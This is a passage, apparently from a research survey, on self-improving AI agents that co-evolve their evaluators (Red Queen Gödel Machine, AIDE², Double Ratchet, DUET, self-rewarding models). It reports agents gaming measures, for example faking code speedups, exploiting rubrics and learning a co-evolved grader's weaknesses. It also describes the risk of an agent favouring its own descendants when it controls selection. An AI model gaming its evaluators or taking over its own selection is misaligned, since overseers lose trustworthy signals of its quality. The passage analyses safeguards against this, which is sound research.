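| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Guessing in the right format would have scored about 0.5. An existing reviewing program designed by people scored 0.630 on the same test, which is a better comparison.

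In the robot task, the full system almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted Darwin machine often only taught it to stand tall. The full system's lead over this hand-adapted version could be due to chance on both tasks, but its lead over the other three methods was statistically significant. Hyperagents thus did about as well without human help as a system that people had adapted to each task.

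### Taking the method to a new task

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general by giving them a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each hyperagent's modification procedure and let it produce new graders for 50 rounds. Hyperagents from the paper and robot runs raised the score from 0.0 to 0.630. The initial hyperagent, with the same number of rounds, stayed at 0.0, and so did agents from the hand-adapted Darwin machine.

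Moving only the modification procedure to the new task gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the task code gave a gain of 0.100. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from how the hyperagents made changes. For example, they had written code to record how each version performed, store notes on what had worked, and detect lopsided answers. This last check found a version that accepted 99 per cent of papers and was right only 49 per cent of the time, and a correction raised accuracy to 63 per cent.

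The initial grader's score of 0.0 was again due to formatting, so some of what transferred may be as basic as producing answers the scoring program can read. The advantage also shrank over time. After 200 rounds with the modification procedure editable again, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier experience sped up the search but did not clearly raise the final score.

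Despite these reservations, the experiments show that an agent can revise how it improves itself and use the revised method elsewhere while the scoring stays outside its control. The criterion stayed the same because the agents could not edit it, whereas Everitt's realistic agent can edit its utility function but has no reason to. The experiments give less evidence about whether performance on the original goal would hold up in a longer run. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the paper-review score rewards agreement with past decisions, including any that were biased.

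### When the agents choose the parents

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, which started as random selection. The final score, averaged over the paper and robot tasks, was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the handcrafted rule from the main runs. Each method had five runs, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

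In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a rule that adds a bonus to the score of any parent with few children. This is a standard way to balance known successes against untried options, and the handcrafted rule does something similar. The agents then added other terms, for instance to reward diversity or to explore more when progress slowed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this extra complexity kept the edited rules from beating the simpler handcrafted one.

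Letting agents edit this rule gives them partial control over selection. In the trial, the newest version chose the next parents, so a version that always favoured its own descendants could have spread without performing better. Zhang and colleagues report no such case, and the final choice of the best agent was still based on an outside score.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) sets a similar boundary. A frozen model rewrites both the scaffold for a task and the strategy for rewriting that scaffold, but the program that runs the strategy rewrites is fixed, and the agent can't control the scoring or the division of tasks. On four text-based games of moderate difficulty, scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on the tasks that guided the search. On a much harder game, they did not rise. The model did so badly there that the scores provided almost no guidance for the search, a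 problem Ashby had foreseen for a homeostat with too many variables.

### Keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation

Many systems have stricter rules for accepting rewrites than the Darwin machine's archive. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), recent agents accept a rewrite either because the model rates it as useful or because one overall score has risen. An overall score can rise even when a patch breaks some tasks, since fixing five and breaking three still gives a gain of two. The paper's proposed rule accepts a patch only if it fixes the tasks that prompted it and does not worsen results on a held-out set.

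*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves an agent that does research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. While working on a task, the agent sees a public score but not the private score used to grade it. The system calculates the private score on held-out data after the agent submits its solution, and the agent's grade is the average of its private scores over all tasks. A second agent, which does not change during the run, reads the earlier versions and their grades and writes a new version. The new version replaces the current one only if its grade is higher.

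In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The agent being revised could not tune its solutions to the private scores, but the agent rewriting it could see them. The best of 99 attempts may also have scored well partly by luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final version on four benchmarks not used in the run, and it matched or beat the engineers' agent on all of them.

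The researchers also measured gaming on a kind of task that the run had not included. Each agent had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors and saw only how fast each piece ran on its own. The researchers then inserted the pieces into real training programs to check whether they still ran faster. The first agent gamed the measure in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the final version in 32 per cent and the engineers' agent in 39 per cent.

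The grade did not directly reward this improvement. A hidden grade favours agents whose solutions hold up on data they have not seen, and this may have made the agents less prone to gaming. However, Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is an instruction added during the run, which reminded the model that a private test would decide its score. Another addition, a rule to distrust unusually high scores, never changed which solution the agent submitted.

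The grade is still noisy even when it is hidden. The seven accepted rewrites raised it by about 0.011 each on average, and the gate lacked the minimum margin that Wang, Dorchen and Jin recommend. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a bad rewrite with a lucky grade becomes the version that all later rewrites build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less exposed to this because its archive keeps other versions that later rewrites can build on.

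The final version of the agent also contains a patch that affects the private scoring. On one task, the scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, which erased the results of all the others. The patch prevents this, so the agent repaired a faulty evaluation that it might have exploited instead. But the agent must have been able to influence the private scoring to some extent, and a patch that made the script ignore failures might also have raised the grade.

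## Agents whose evaluators are replaced during the search

Hyperagents could rewrite how they worked and how they improved, but not how the benchmark scored them. A fixed benchmark keeps scores comparable, but an agent can become too capable for it to measure further progress, and no benchmark can directly score something like a new scientific paper. In 2026, several research groups built systems that change the evaluator as well as the agent during the search for better agents. Each group had to decide what, if anything, to check a new evaluator against.

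A team led from the University of Cambridge published the Red Queen Gödel Machine in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. The name comes from biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that a species must keep adapting because the species around it adapt too. Alex Iacob, the paper's first author, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that a fixed test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it", and that the test's quality therefore limits how good the agent can become.

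### One epoch of the Red Queen machine

The Red Queen machine rates an agent partly by its descendants, as the Huxley machine does. Each version in its archive includes the procedure that writes the edits, as a hyperagent does. But each version also contains an agent and an evaluator, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer, and an edit can change either or both.

The program divides the search into epochs. During an epoch, a frozen copy of one reviewer scores every writer's papers. Edits keep producing new reviewers, but the program does not yet use them to score writers. At each checkpoint, it compares the reviewer in use with challengers from the archive. Each checkpoint comes about twice as far into the search as the one before. The comparison uses fixed labels from outside the system:

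| Agent | Evaluator | Labels that serve as the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Coder, on the Polyglot exercises | Code reviewer | Human decisions to accept or reject code changes |
| Coder, on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks | Code reviewer | Whether a patch passed the task's tests |
| Paper writer | Paper reviewer | Decisions to accept or reject human-written papers |
| Proof writer | Proof grader | Human grades for Olympiad proofs |

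If a reviewer has judged S of these items correctly and F wrongly, its score is the 5th percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. This estimate is cautious, since the reviewer's true accuracy should exceed it with 95 per cent probability. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 items scores about 0.64, while one that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73 because it has judged more items. A challenger replaces the reviewer in use only if its score is higher.

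The writers' scores play no part in this choice. *DecoEvo*, which describes another system that revises solvers and marking rubrics together, warns that if the solver's score decides which rubric to keep, apparent progress can come from a rubric that is easier to satisfy. The essay-writing agent made this kind of apparent progress when it moved weight in its marking scheme from substance to style.

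The part of the system that writes edits can change every file in its workspace, including its own prompts and tools. It cannot change the labels, the scoring program or the rule for replacing evaluators, and it never sees the results used to select agents.

The University of Cambridge describes the evaluation as getting harder as the agent improves, but the rule for replacing evaluators rewards agreement with the labels, which can also make evaluators more lenient. On Polyglot, each new code reviewer used narrower criteria for failing a patch. The first new reviewer's instructions were to prefer a pass when the evidence was balanced.

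### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts nine of writer A's ten papers. A stricter reviewer then takes over and accepts four of A's next ten. It also accepts six out of ten papers by a new writer, B. (These figures are invented.)

| Writer | Accepted by the old reviewer | Accepted by the new reviewer | All results together | New results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 13 of 20, or 65% | 40% |
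| B | – | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10, or 60% | 60% |

If the program pools the results, writer A ranks above writer B, although B did better under the only reviewer that has judged both. A leads because some of its scores date from when the marking was easier, and the program would keep breeding new writers from it.

The Red Queen machine prevents this with selective erasure. It records which evaluators affected each result. When it replaces an evaluator, it erases the results that depended on the old one and recalculates all the ratings from the remaining results. Results that do not depend on an evaluator, such as whether a patch passed its tests or whether a reviewer agreed with a human label, remain valid. The agents stay in the archive, and the machine scores them again when the search returns to them.

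*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports that replacements permanently changed the ranking of agents. In a run without erasure, however, the rankings before and after a replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

The evidence that erasure improves reviewers is weaker. In paper-writing runs with another model, the reviewer's accuracy on the labels was 95.0 per cent with the full method and 92.9 per cent without erasure, but the margins of error were about ten points. In runs that never replaced the reviewer, accuracy was only 78.2 per cent. That reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although half of the human-written papers in the data set were rejections.

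Erasure also limits which agents can be compared. Coders have test results, and reviewers and graders have human or test labels, so their records are comparable throughout a run. Writers and proof writers have only the verdicts of the evaluator in use at the time. Their search scores can show which writer the current reviewer rates highest, but not whether that writer is better than the winner of an earlier epoch. To compare winners from different epochs, the researchers needed a common panel to judge their work afterwards.

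### How much accuracy replacements can lose

Let Q(e) be the accuracy of evaluator e on the full set of labels, and let b(e) be the program's estimate of Q(e). If the program tests every candidate on every label, b(e) equals Q(e). Each replacement then raises Q, so with N equally weighted labels there can be at most N replacements.

Usually the program has only a sample of results for each candidate. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* proves that if no estimate is wrong by more than η, and the program picks the candidate e′ with the highest estimate, then

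Q(e′) ≥ Q(e) − 2η

where e is the evaluator it replaces. The error counts twice for the same reason as in Wang, Dorchen and Jin's two-test gate: both estimates can be wrong. Suppose η is 3 percentage points. A reviewer with a true accuracy of 80 per cent may get an estimate of 77, and lose its place to a reviewer with a true accuracy of 75 and an estimate of 78. The loss is 5 points, within the limit of 6.

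The paper's bound covers a single replacement. The following derivation, which is not from the paper, extends the bound to a series of replacements.

Suppose the program makes fresh estimates at every checkpoint and compares the reviewer in use only with new challengers. At the next checkpoint, the 75 per cent reviewer may get an estimate of 72 and be replaced by a reviewer with a true accuracy of 70 and an estimate of 73. Each replacement can lower true accuracy by up to 2η, so k replacements can lower it by up to 2kη. With η at 3 points, five replacements could lower it by as much as 30 points, even though every estimate was accurate to within 3. The errors are unlikely to all fall the wrong way, but picking the highest of many estimates favours reviewers whose estimates are too high by chance.

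Now suppose the program keeps the estimate it first made for each reviewer. The 75 per cent reviewer took over with an estimate of 78, so its successor needs a higher one. A reviewer with a true accuracy of 70 cannot get an estimate above 73, so it cannot take over. The estimates rise with every replacement from the first evaluator, e₀, to the latest, eₖ, and therefore

Q(eₖ) ≥ b(eₖ) − η > b(e₀) − η ≥ Q(e₀) − 2η

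The series can lose at most 2η in total, or 6 points in this example, however long it is. The drawback is that a reviewer whose estimate was too high by chance may be kept over a better one.

Fresh estimates are also safe if the first reviewer remains a candidate at every checkpoint. The full form of the paper's bound guarantees that the winner is at most 2η worse than the best candidate in the comparison, so it is also at most 2η worse than the first reviewer. This is the same remedy as comparing each essay with the first version as well as the latest.

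The Red Queen machine falls between these cases because it keeps its results on the labels after a replacement, but its estimates change as more results arrive. In the DeepSWE run, it replaced the reviewer 11 times using only 8 different reviewers, so some retired reviewers must have returned, which could not have happened if the estimates were fixed. As long as retired reviewers remain candidates, their return also limits how far accuracy can fall.

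All these limits apply to a reviewer's accuracy on the labelled items, not to how well the reviewer judges work that differs from them.

### Results on code

On DeepSWE, tests already measure whether a coder has succeeded, so the reviewer's verdict is an additional signal. The baseline for the Red Queen machine was a search that used the same kind of self-editing agents and the Huxley machine's ratings but kept its evaluation fixed. The best Red Queen coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1 per cent) and the baseline's best coder solved 21 (75.0 per cent), a difference of only two tasks. The Red Queen search also used more computation to find its best coder, 587 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) compared with 429 million.

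The reviewers' verdicts probably did not produce this gain. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the failing patches it saw and nearly all the passing ones, so its verdicts did little to distinguish the two. The last reviewer was more discriminating, accepting 20.8 per cent of failing patches but only 35.0 per cent of passing ones. But it took over after the search had found the winning coder.

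The reviewers may have helped in other ways. Of the code edits that the program accepted in that run, 83 per cent changed shared code or both roles, so work on the reviewer could also have improved the coder. One experiment on 28 tasks cannot separate these explanations.

The promotions followed the rule, since the reviewer's score on the labels rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, but a reviewer can improve on this measure and still be nearly useless.

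### Results on papers and proofs

A panel of four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. The table gives the percentage that each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer at a similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt written by people | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Reviewer from Hyperagents | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
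| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The best Red Queen writer had an average acceptance rate of 40.5 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent for the baseline. Finding that writer took about five times as much computation, so the fairer comparison is 38.8 per cent against 21.8. Without the Red Queen machine's own reviewer, the best writer averages 43.7 per cent and the baseline 25.7 per cent, so the advantage does not depend on that reviewer.

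No human expert judged the papers. The four AI reviewers disagreed about what makes a paper good enough, with acceptance rates for the same writer's work ranging from 5 to 86 per cent. The results show that the Red Queen writers were better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some they had not trained with, but not that their science was better.

In the proof experiment, which prover scored highest depended on the choice of graders. Each prover answered 20 Olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked each answer out of 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 3.73 for the baseline and 4.07 for a human-designed program for such problems. One of the graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader's marks, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed program 4.08.

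The difference is clearest in the share of proofs with full marks. For the other provers, all three graders gave full marks to the same share of proofs. For the best Red Queen prover, the two independent graders gave full marks to 40 and 45 per cent of proofs, while the grader that had evolved with it gave them to 60 per cent. With 20 problems, this gap could be chance, but it could also have arisen because the prover had learned the grader's weaknesses. Checking the grader against human grades does not rule this out, because the human-graded proofs were written by people or other programs.

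### Adding the old reviewer's acceptances to the test

The paper reviewers had a similar problem. Their labels came from human-written papers, but they were used to judge AI-written ones. The reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

To correct such leniency, the Red Queen machine can keep the AI-written papers that a reviewer accepted before it lost its place. In the next epoch, challengers earn part of their score by rejecting these papers. With p₊ as a reviewer's accuracy on good human-written papers, p₋ its accuracy on bad ones, and r the share of the old reviewer's acceptances that it rejects, its score becomes

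½p₊ + ¼p₋ + ¼r

The search then selected a reviewer that accepted 32 per cent of human-written papers and 29 to 31 per cent of those by the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80 per cent, down from 84 per cent for an earlier reviewer in the same run.

This correction solves the unequal treatment, but the program assumes the old reviewer was wrong every time it accepted an AI-written paper, and nobody checks whether some of those papers were good. Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are about equally good.

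A quarter of the score now also depends on papers that the system produced, and the guarantee is weaker because these papers change from one replacement to the next. If changing the pool of papers can alter any reviewer's score by up to δ, a replacement can lose up to 2η + δ on the combined score. The human labels stay fixed and still determine three quarters of the combined score.

### Double Ratchet: a metric built on ten labelled items

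The Red Queen experiments used 100 or more labelled items for most of their evaluators. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build an evaluator from far fewer. Their system, Double Ratchet, jointly improves an agent's skills (written instructions that it stores and reuses) and the metric that scores its work.

The metric combines small detectors, each of which detects one kind of fault. For a written report, one detector might find claims without a source and another might find repeated paragraphs. The program creates, revises and removes detectors to find a combination that agrees with the labels on ten reference items. It also favours metrics that fit the consensus about unlabelled outputs. A second set of labelled items, which the search never reads, is used to audit the metric. People can examine each detector separately, which makes the metric easier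 to inspect than a language model that only returns a score.

Double Ratchet was tested on writing code, writing database queries for businesses, and writing reports that have no correct answer to compare with. On held-out tasks, it achieved between 88 and 110 per cent of the gain that the same skill loop made with the correct answers or the best available rubric. For example, if the loop raised the agent's score from 60 to 70 with the correct answers, and Double Ratchet raised it from 60 to 69, Double Ratchet would have achieved 90 per cent of the gain. A result above 100 per cent is possible because the best available rubric may have faults and because scores are noisy.

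Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When they removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the labelled items, it collapsed into a "vacuous detector" that no longer distinguished good work from bad. Removing the procedure for managing and retiring detectors did not cause this collapse. This is direct evidence that ten labels can keep an evolving criterion from becoming meaningless. Consensus alone could not do so, perhaps because a metric that finds no faults in anything is always consistent.

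Despite the labels, the evolved skills in the report-writing task exploited the rubric, which an independent judge revealed by examining the reports. Adding one detector fixed the problem. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77 per cent of the pairs it decided. The fix depended on a judge outside the loop, so any fault that judge also missed would have remained.

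### DUET: a grader that learns without labels

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) went further and used no labels in its updates. A solver carries out tasks such as editing spreadsheets or researching financial questions, and a grader scores the results and writes a critique. An updating agent revises the grader's instructions in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones, so that a change in the scores is easier to trace to one of them. It can make only a limited number of edits at a time, and the limit shrinks during the run.

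DUET normally uses a labelled validation set after each round to choose the best saved solver and grader and to decide when to stop. A version with a fixed number of rounds and no validation set did about as well.

On the financial questions, the score of DUET's solver rose from 92.8 to 96.5. Two other methods that kept the original grader reached 94.0 and 94.4. With the benchmark's own evaluator, they reached 95.7 and 95.9, still slightly below DUET, which did not use it. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, DUET's solver did better with the benchmark's evaluator, beating the human expert's version 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent with an evolving grader. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

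The grader also improved on at least some tasks, as measured by how often it agreed with the benchmark's evaluator about which of two outputs was better. Agreement rose from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent on the financial questions and from 68.4 to 78.5 per cent on GDPval, but by less than one point on the other two benchmarks. The evaluator for the financial questions is itself a language model, and no people judged any of the results.

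In one test, Gao and colleagues began with deliberately bad instructions. DUET removed the harmful parts in its first update, and the solver ended at 95.8, although the grader barely improved. The labels did not prompt this correction. The language model that wrote the updates already contained some information about what good work looks like, and its weights did not change. That fixed information probably served as a reference, though nobody had designed it to.

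### Verify by Doing: looking for evidence

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also works without ground-truth labels, but puts more effort into checking. Its evaluator uses tools to inspect what the agent has done. For example, an early version checked a budget workbook only for the right labels and headers. An updated version read the cells, recalculated the totals and compared them.

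The system works on one task at a time, for up to three rounds. When it proposes a new evaluator, both the old and the new one inspect the same outputs. A reviewer with fixed instructions then compares their reports twice, once in each order, because language models can favour whichever report they read first. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its report both times. The system adopts a change to the agent only if the evaluator prefers a new output from the changed agent. If the evaluator prefers an output from an earlier round, the system submits that output but does not adopt the change.

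The task wording, the reviewer's instructions and the rules for accepting changes all stay fixed, so the evaluator can be right or wrong, for example about whether a total in the workbook adds up. But the same language model fills all the roles, so the evaluator and the reviewer can share a misunderstanding. In one case, the system wrongly treated the date on a file as a business date and chose a failing output.

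Lin and colleagues used AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, to compare their method with a Red Queen machine that they had adapted to run without labels.

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no changes | 22.3% |
| Red Queen machine without its labels | 33.7% |
| Verify by Doing, evaluator fixed | 35.4% |
| Verify by Doing, full method | 37.0% |
| Fixed search using the benchmark's scores | 42.6% |

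Letting the evaluator change added 1.6 points. The full method also rejected 89.3 per cent of the changes that made an agent's output worse, compared with 71.2 per cent for the adapted Red Queen machine. These results do not show that Verify by Doing is better than the original Red Queen machine, which was designed to use labels that the adapted version did not have.

The last row gives an idea of how much reliable outside feedback helps, although that method's result is inflated because it chose its outputs using the same scores that the table reports. The 5.6-point gap suggests that careful inspection can replace some, but not all, outside feedback.

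### What each system keeps from outside

| System | Outside reference | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen machine | Human or test labels at every replacement | An adapted version still improved on a single attempt |
| Double Ratchet | Ten labelled items, a hidden audit and an independent judge | The metric collapsed when the search lost the labelled items |
| DUET | A labelled validation set for choosing versions and stopping | Results were about the same |
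| Verify by Doing | No labels, but fixed task requirements and rules for acceptance | – |

Removing the labels ruined Double Ratchet's metric but made little difference to DUET. One likely reason is that Double Ratchet searches more extensively. It tries many combinations of detectors and keeps those that score best, so without labels it will tend to find combinations that score well for the wrong reasons. DUET makes a few small edits, and a language model has to justify each one from the evidence. The systems without labels also ran briefly. Verify by Doing starts afresh on every task, which leaves drift little time to build up. Lin and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the improvement would last over a longer run.

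### How narrow can an anchor be?

Ten labels are few enough for a bad metric to match by luck. If each label is either "good" or "bad", a metric that is right 74 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of matching all ten. If a program tries 1,000 metrics that guess at random, about one will match them all. Double Ratchet's hidden audit matters because a metric that got through by luck would probably fail on new items. *SkillCoach* (2026) describes a system that tests a revised rubric on even fewer items before accepting it, normally a hidden set of five recorded attempts at the task. Random guessing would get five yes-or-no verdicts right about 31 times in 1,000.

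More labels reduce this risk, but they do not guarantee a good judge. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used 300 expert labels to develop and test a judge that looks for illegitimate shortcuts in solutions to science problems. Testing against the labels showed that the judge wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the sound solutions and missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. If half of an agent's solutions used shortcuts, about a third of those that passed this judge would still use them. An agent that produced new versions from the passing solutions could come to specialise in the shortcuts the judge misses.

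An evaluator's reliability also depends on whether the labelled items resemble the work it will judge. The Red Queen machine's paper reviewer agreed with most human decisions but still needed a correction for AI-written papers, because its labels included none. Twenty AI-written papers with careful human verdicts could have revealed the problem, even if a thousand more human-written papers might not have. As the agent changes, its work may become less like the labelled items, so items that represented the goal at the start of a search may no longer do so at the end.

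New labels would help, but someone outside the system would have to supply them, and the agent must not be able to influence which ones are chosen. The labels can also be wrong. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* acknowledges that the human decisions and grades it uses are imperfect, and that even a good anchor limits evaluators to the judgements it contains. If conferences undervalue careful replications, a reviewer that learns to predict their decisions will undervalue them too, which will raise its score on the anchor.

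## Language models that learn from their own verdicts

The Red Queen machine changes its evaluator only at checkpoints, after comparing candidate evaluators on fixed labels. Self-rewarding training has no such checkpoint. A single language model writes answers and grades them, and training on the grades changes the weights used for both tasks, so the evaluator changes every round.

Developers often train a chatbot with a separate reward model, which learns from human preferences and then stays frozen. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) argued that a frozen reward model limits how good the chatbot can become, and proposed letting the two improve together.

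### One round of self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
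2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The program averages the three grades.
4. The program pairs the answer that has the highest grade with the one that has the lowest, and drops the prompt if they tie.
5. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the first answer of each pair more probable relative to the second.

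If the four answers score 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0, the model learns to prefer the first to the last. The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

The grading instructions stay the same, but the model that interprets them changes. In the essay example, the marking scheme would be fixed, but the agent would decide what counts as a sound argument.

The loop had some outside help. During each round, the researchers saved the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from another company, compare each saved version's answers with those of the previous one. They used these comparisons to decide when to end the round, so Claude 2 helped determine which version became the next judge, although it gave no rewards.

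### What the first experiment found

| Measure | Human examples only | After one self-graded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of two answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

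GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so the win rates are now useful only for comparing the rounds. The second row is the best evidence for the method, because the human rankings came from outside the loop and the model had not trained on them. The model's grading improved slightly even though the self-graded rounds included no new training examples of grading.

The answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the rise in wins, since language-model judges tend to score long answers higher. Accuracy on the mathematics and factual questions fell from the first self-graded round, although a broader test of knowledge stayed level. Yuan and colleagues note that their training prompts had little to do with these tests, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that earlier self-rewarding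 methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution.

### Judging the judgments

If a model's answers improve but its grading does not, it may learn to exploit its own judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore trains the grading as well. Llama 3 8B writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer eleven times. The program picks the answer whose grades vary most. The model then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares the judgments of that answer two at a time. It learns to prefer the judgment that did best in these comparisons over the one that did worst.

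After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. Self-rewarding training without the meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent. To discourage long answers, both versions used a fixed rule that the program choose the shortest answer with nearly the top grade as the good example. This kept the average length near 2,000 characters.

The meta-judge deteriorated after a single round of training. It had preferred the judgment with the higher grade in 63 per cent of comparisons, and afterwards did so in 98 per cent. When two judgments gave the same grade, it chose the first 48 per cent of the time before training and 88 per cent afterwards. Training on these verdicts made the judge grade more generously, raising its average grade from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

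Higher grades do no harm by themselves, because the training uses only their order. Raising every grade by half a point would leave the pairs unchanged. But grades are capped at 5, so good and excellent answers end up close together. The judge partly compensated by giving grades such as 4.75, although its instructions called for whole numbers.

The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds, and report that the bias towards the first position hindered further improvement in the third. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. Adding a meta-judge does not provide an independent check, because the same weights produce the grades and the verdicts on them, so a bias towards generosity can affect both.

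### Familiar answers and fading contrast

A judge may also prefer its own style. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* cites work by Panickssery and others, who found that models better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly. In self-rewarding training, the judge writes all the candidates, so it cannot favour its own work over another writer's. It could still favour the answers most typical of its style, which would narrow that style with each round. The same paper cites an experiment by Pan and others in which a model repeatedly revised essays, and the evaluating model's scores rose while the quality of the essays stalled or fell.

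The grading prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instructs the model to disregard the length and order of the answers and the names of the assistants. But how well this instruction is followed depends on the same model that is being trained.

Another problem arises even if every grade is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, start from the size of a learning step in DPO, which is proportional to

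(1 − σ(r̂)) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here π is the model's probability of writing an answer, and ∇log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely. The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The second factor is the difference between the directions for the two answers. If the answers are nearly the same, the directions nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing.

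This happens because training improves the model's worst answers along with its best. Over four rounds, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, as graded by an outside model, shrank to a ninth of its original size. As the gap shrinks, the model changes less each round, so it may appear to have finished learning when its answers have only become too similar in quality for it to learn much from comparing them.

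Wang and colleagues restore the contrast between good and rejected answers by using the initial model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it gets a lower grade than the current model's worst. They also train a temporary next version of the model and use its best answers as good examples. With the same amount of computation, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4 per cent with this method, compared with 19.7 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding training.

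The old answers keep the training signal strong, but they provide no check on the grades, which still come from the current model. If the model undervalues a good early answer, the method will train it to avoid such answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the model only imitates the answers it graded highest. The model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.7 to 9.6 per cent over two rounds, then fell to 8.8 in the third and 6.6 in the fourth, so a two-round experiment would have missed the decline.

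### When agreement replaces correctness

Some methods need no grades at all. They may reward the answer that a model gives most often, or the one it considers most probable. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a form of self-rewarding training in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. Training then tries to match

log [π′(a)/π(a)] − log [π′(b)/π(b)] = log π(a) − log π(b)

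where π is the current model, π′ is the next one, and a and b are two answers. Rearranging gives

π′(a)/π′(b) = [π(a)/π(b)]²

If training succeeds completely, each round squares the odds between the answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent. It gives A 69 per cent of the time after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

The calculation is the same whether or not a is correct. Three rounds make an unreliable model reliable if a is right, but if a is a common misconception, they make the model almost certain to give it. A majority vote has the same weakness, since a mistake repeated in six of ten attempts would win. Gains from such training can last on questions where the model's most likely answer is usually right, which fits Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that self-rewarding draws on existing knowledge. Checking whether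 that answer is usually right requires correct answers from another source.

A model's answers also become more consistent during this training, whether they are right or wrong, so consistency is not a valid test of whether the training has worked.

### ANCHOR: advice from a second model

Two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) and R-Zero, let models invent their own tasks. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them and a verifier checks the results, for example by running code. The proposer gets a higher reward for tasks near the limit of the solver's ability. Running code is a better check than having the model judge its own answers, but the proposer still determines what the solver practises.

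In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen models with these systems. Mathematics scores rose for all six models and coding scores for five. They also gave each model 41 cases in which records of past successes might lead it to take a shortcut, such as refunding every unhappy customer. The table shows in how many cases each model avoided the shortcut.

| Model and training system | Before training | After training | With a fixed safety prompt | With ANCHOR |
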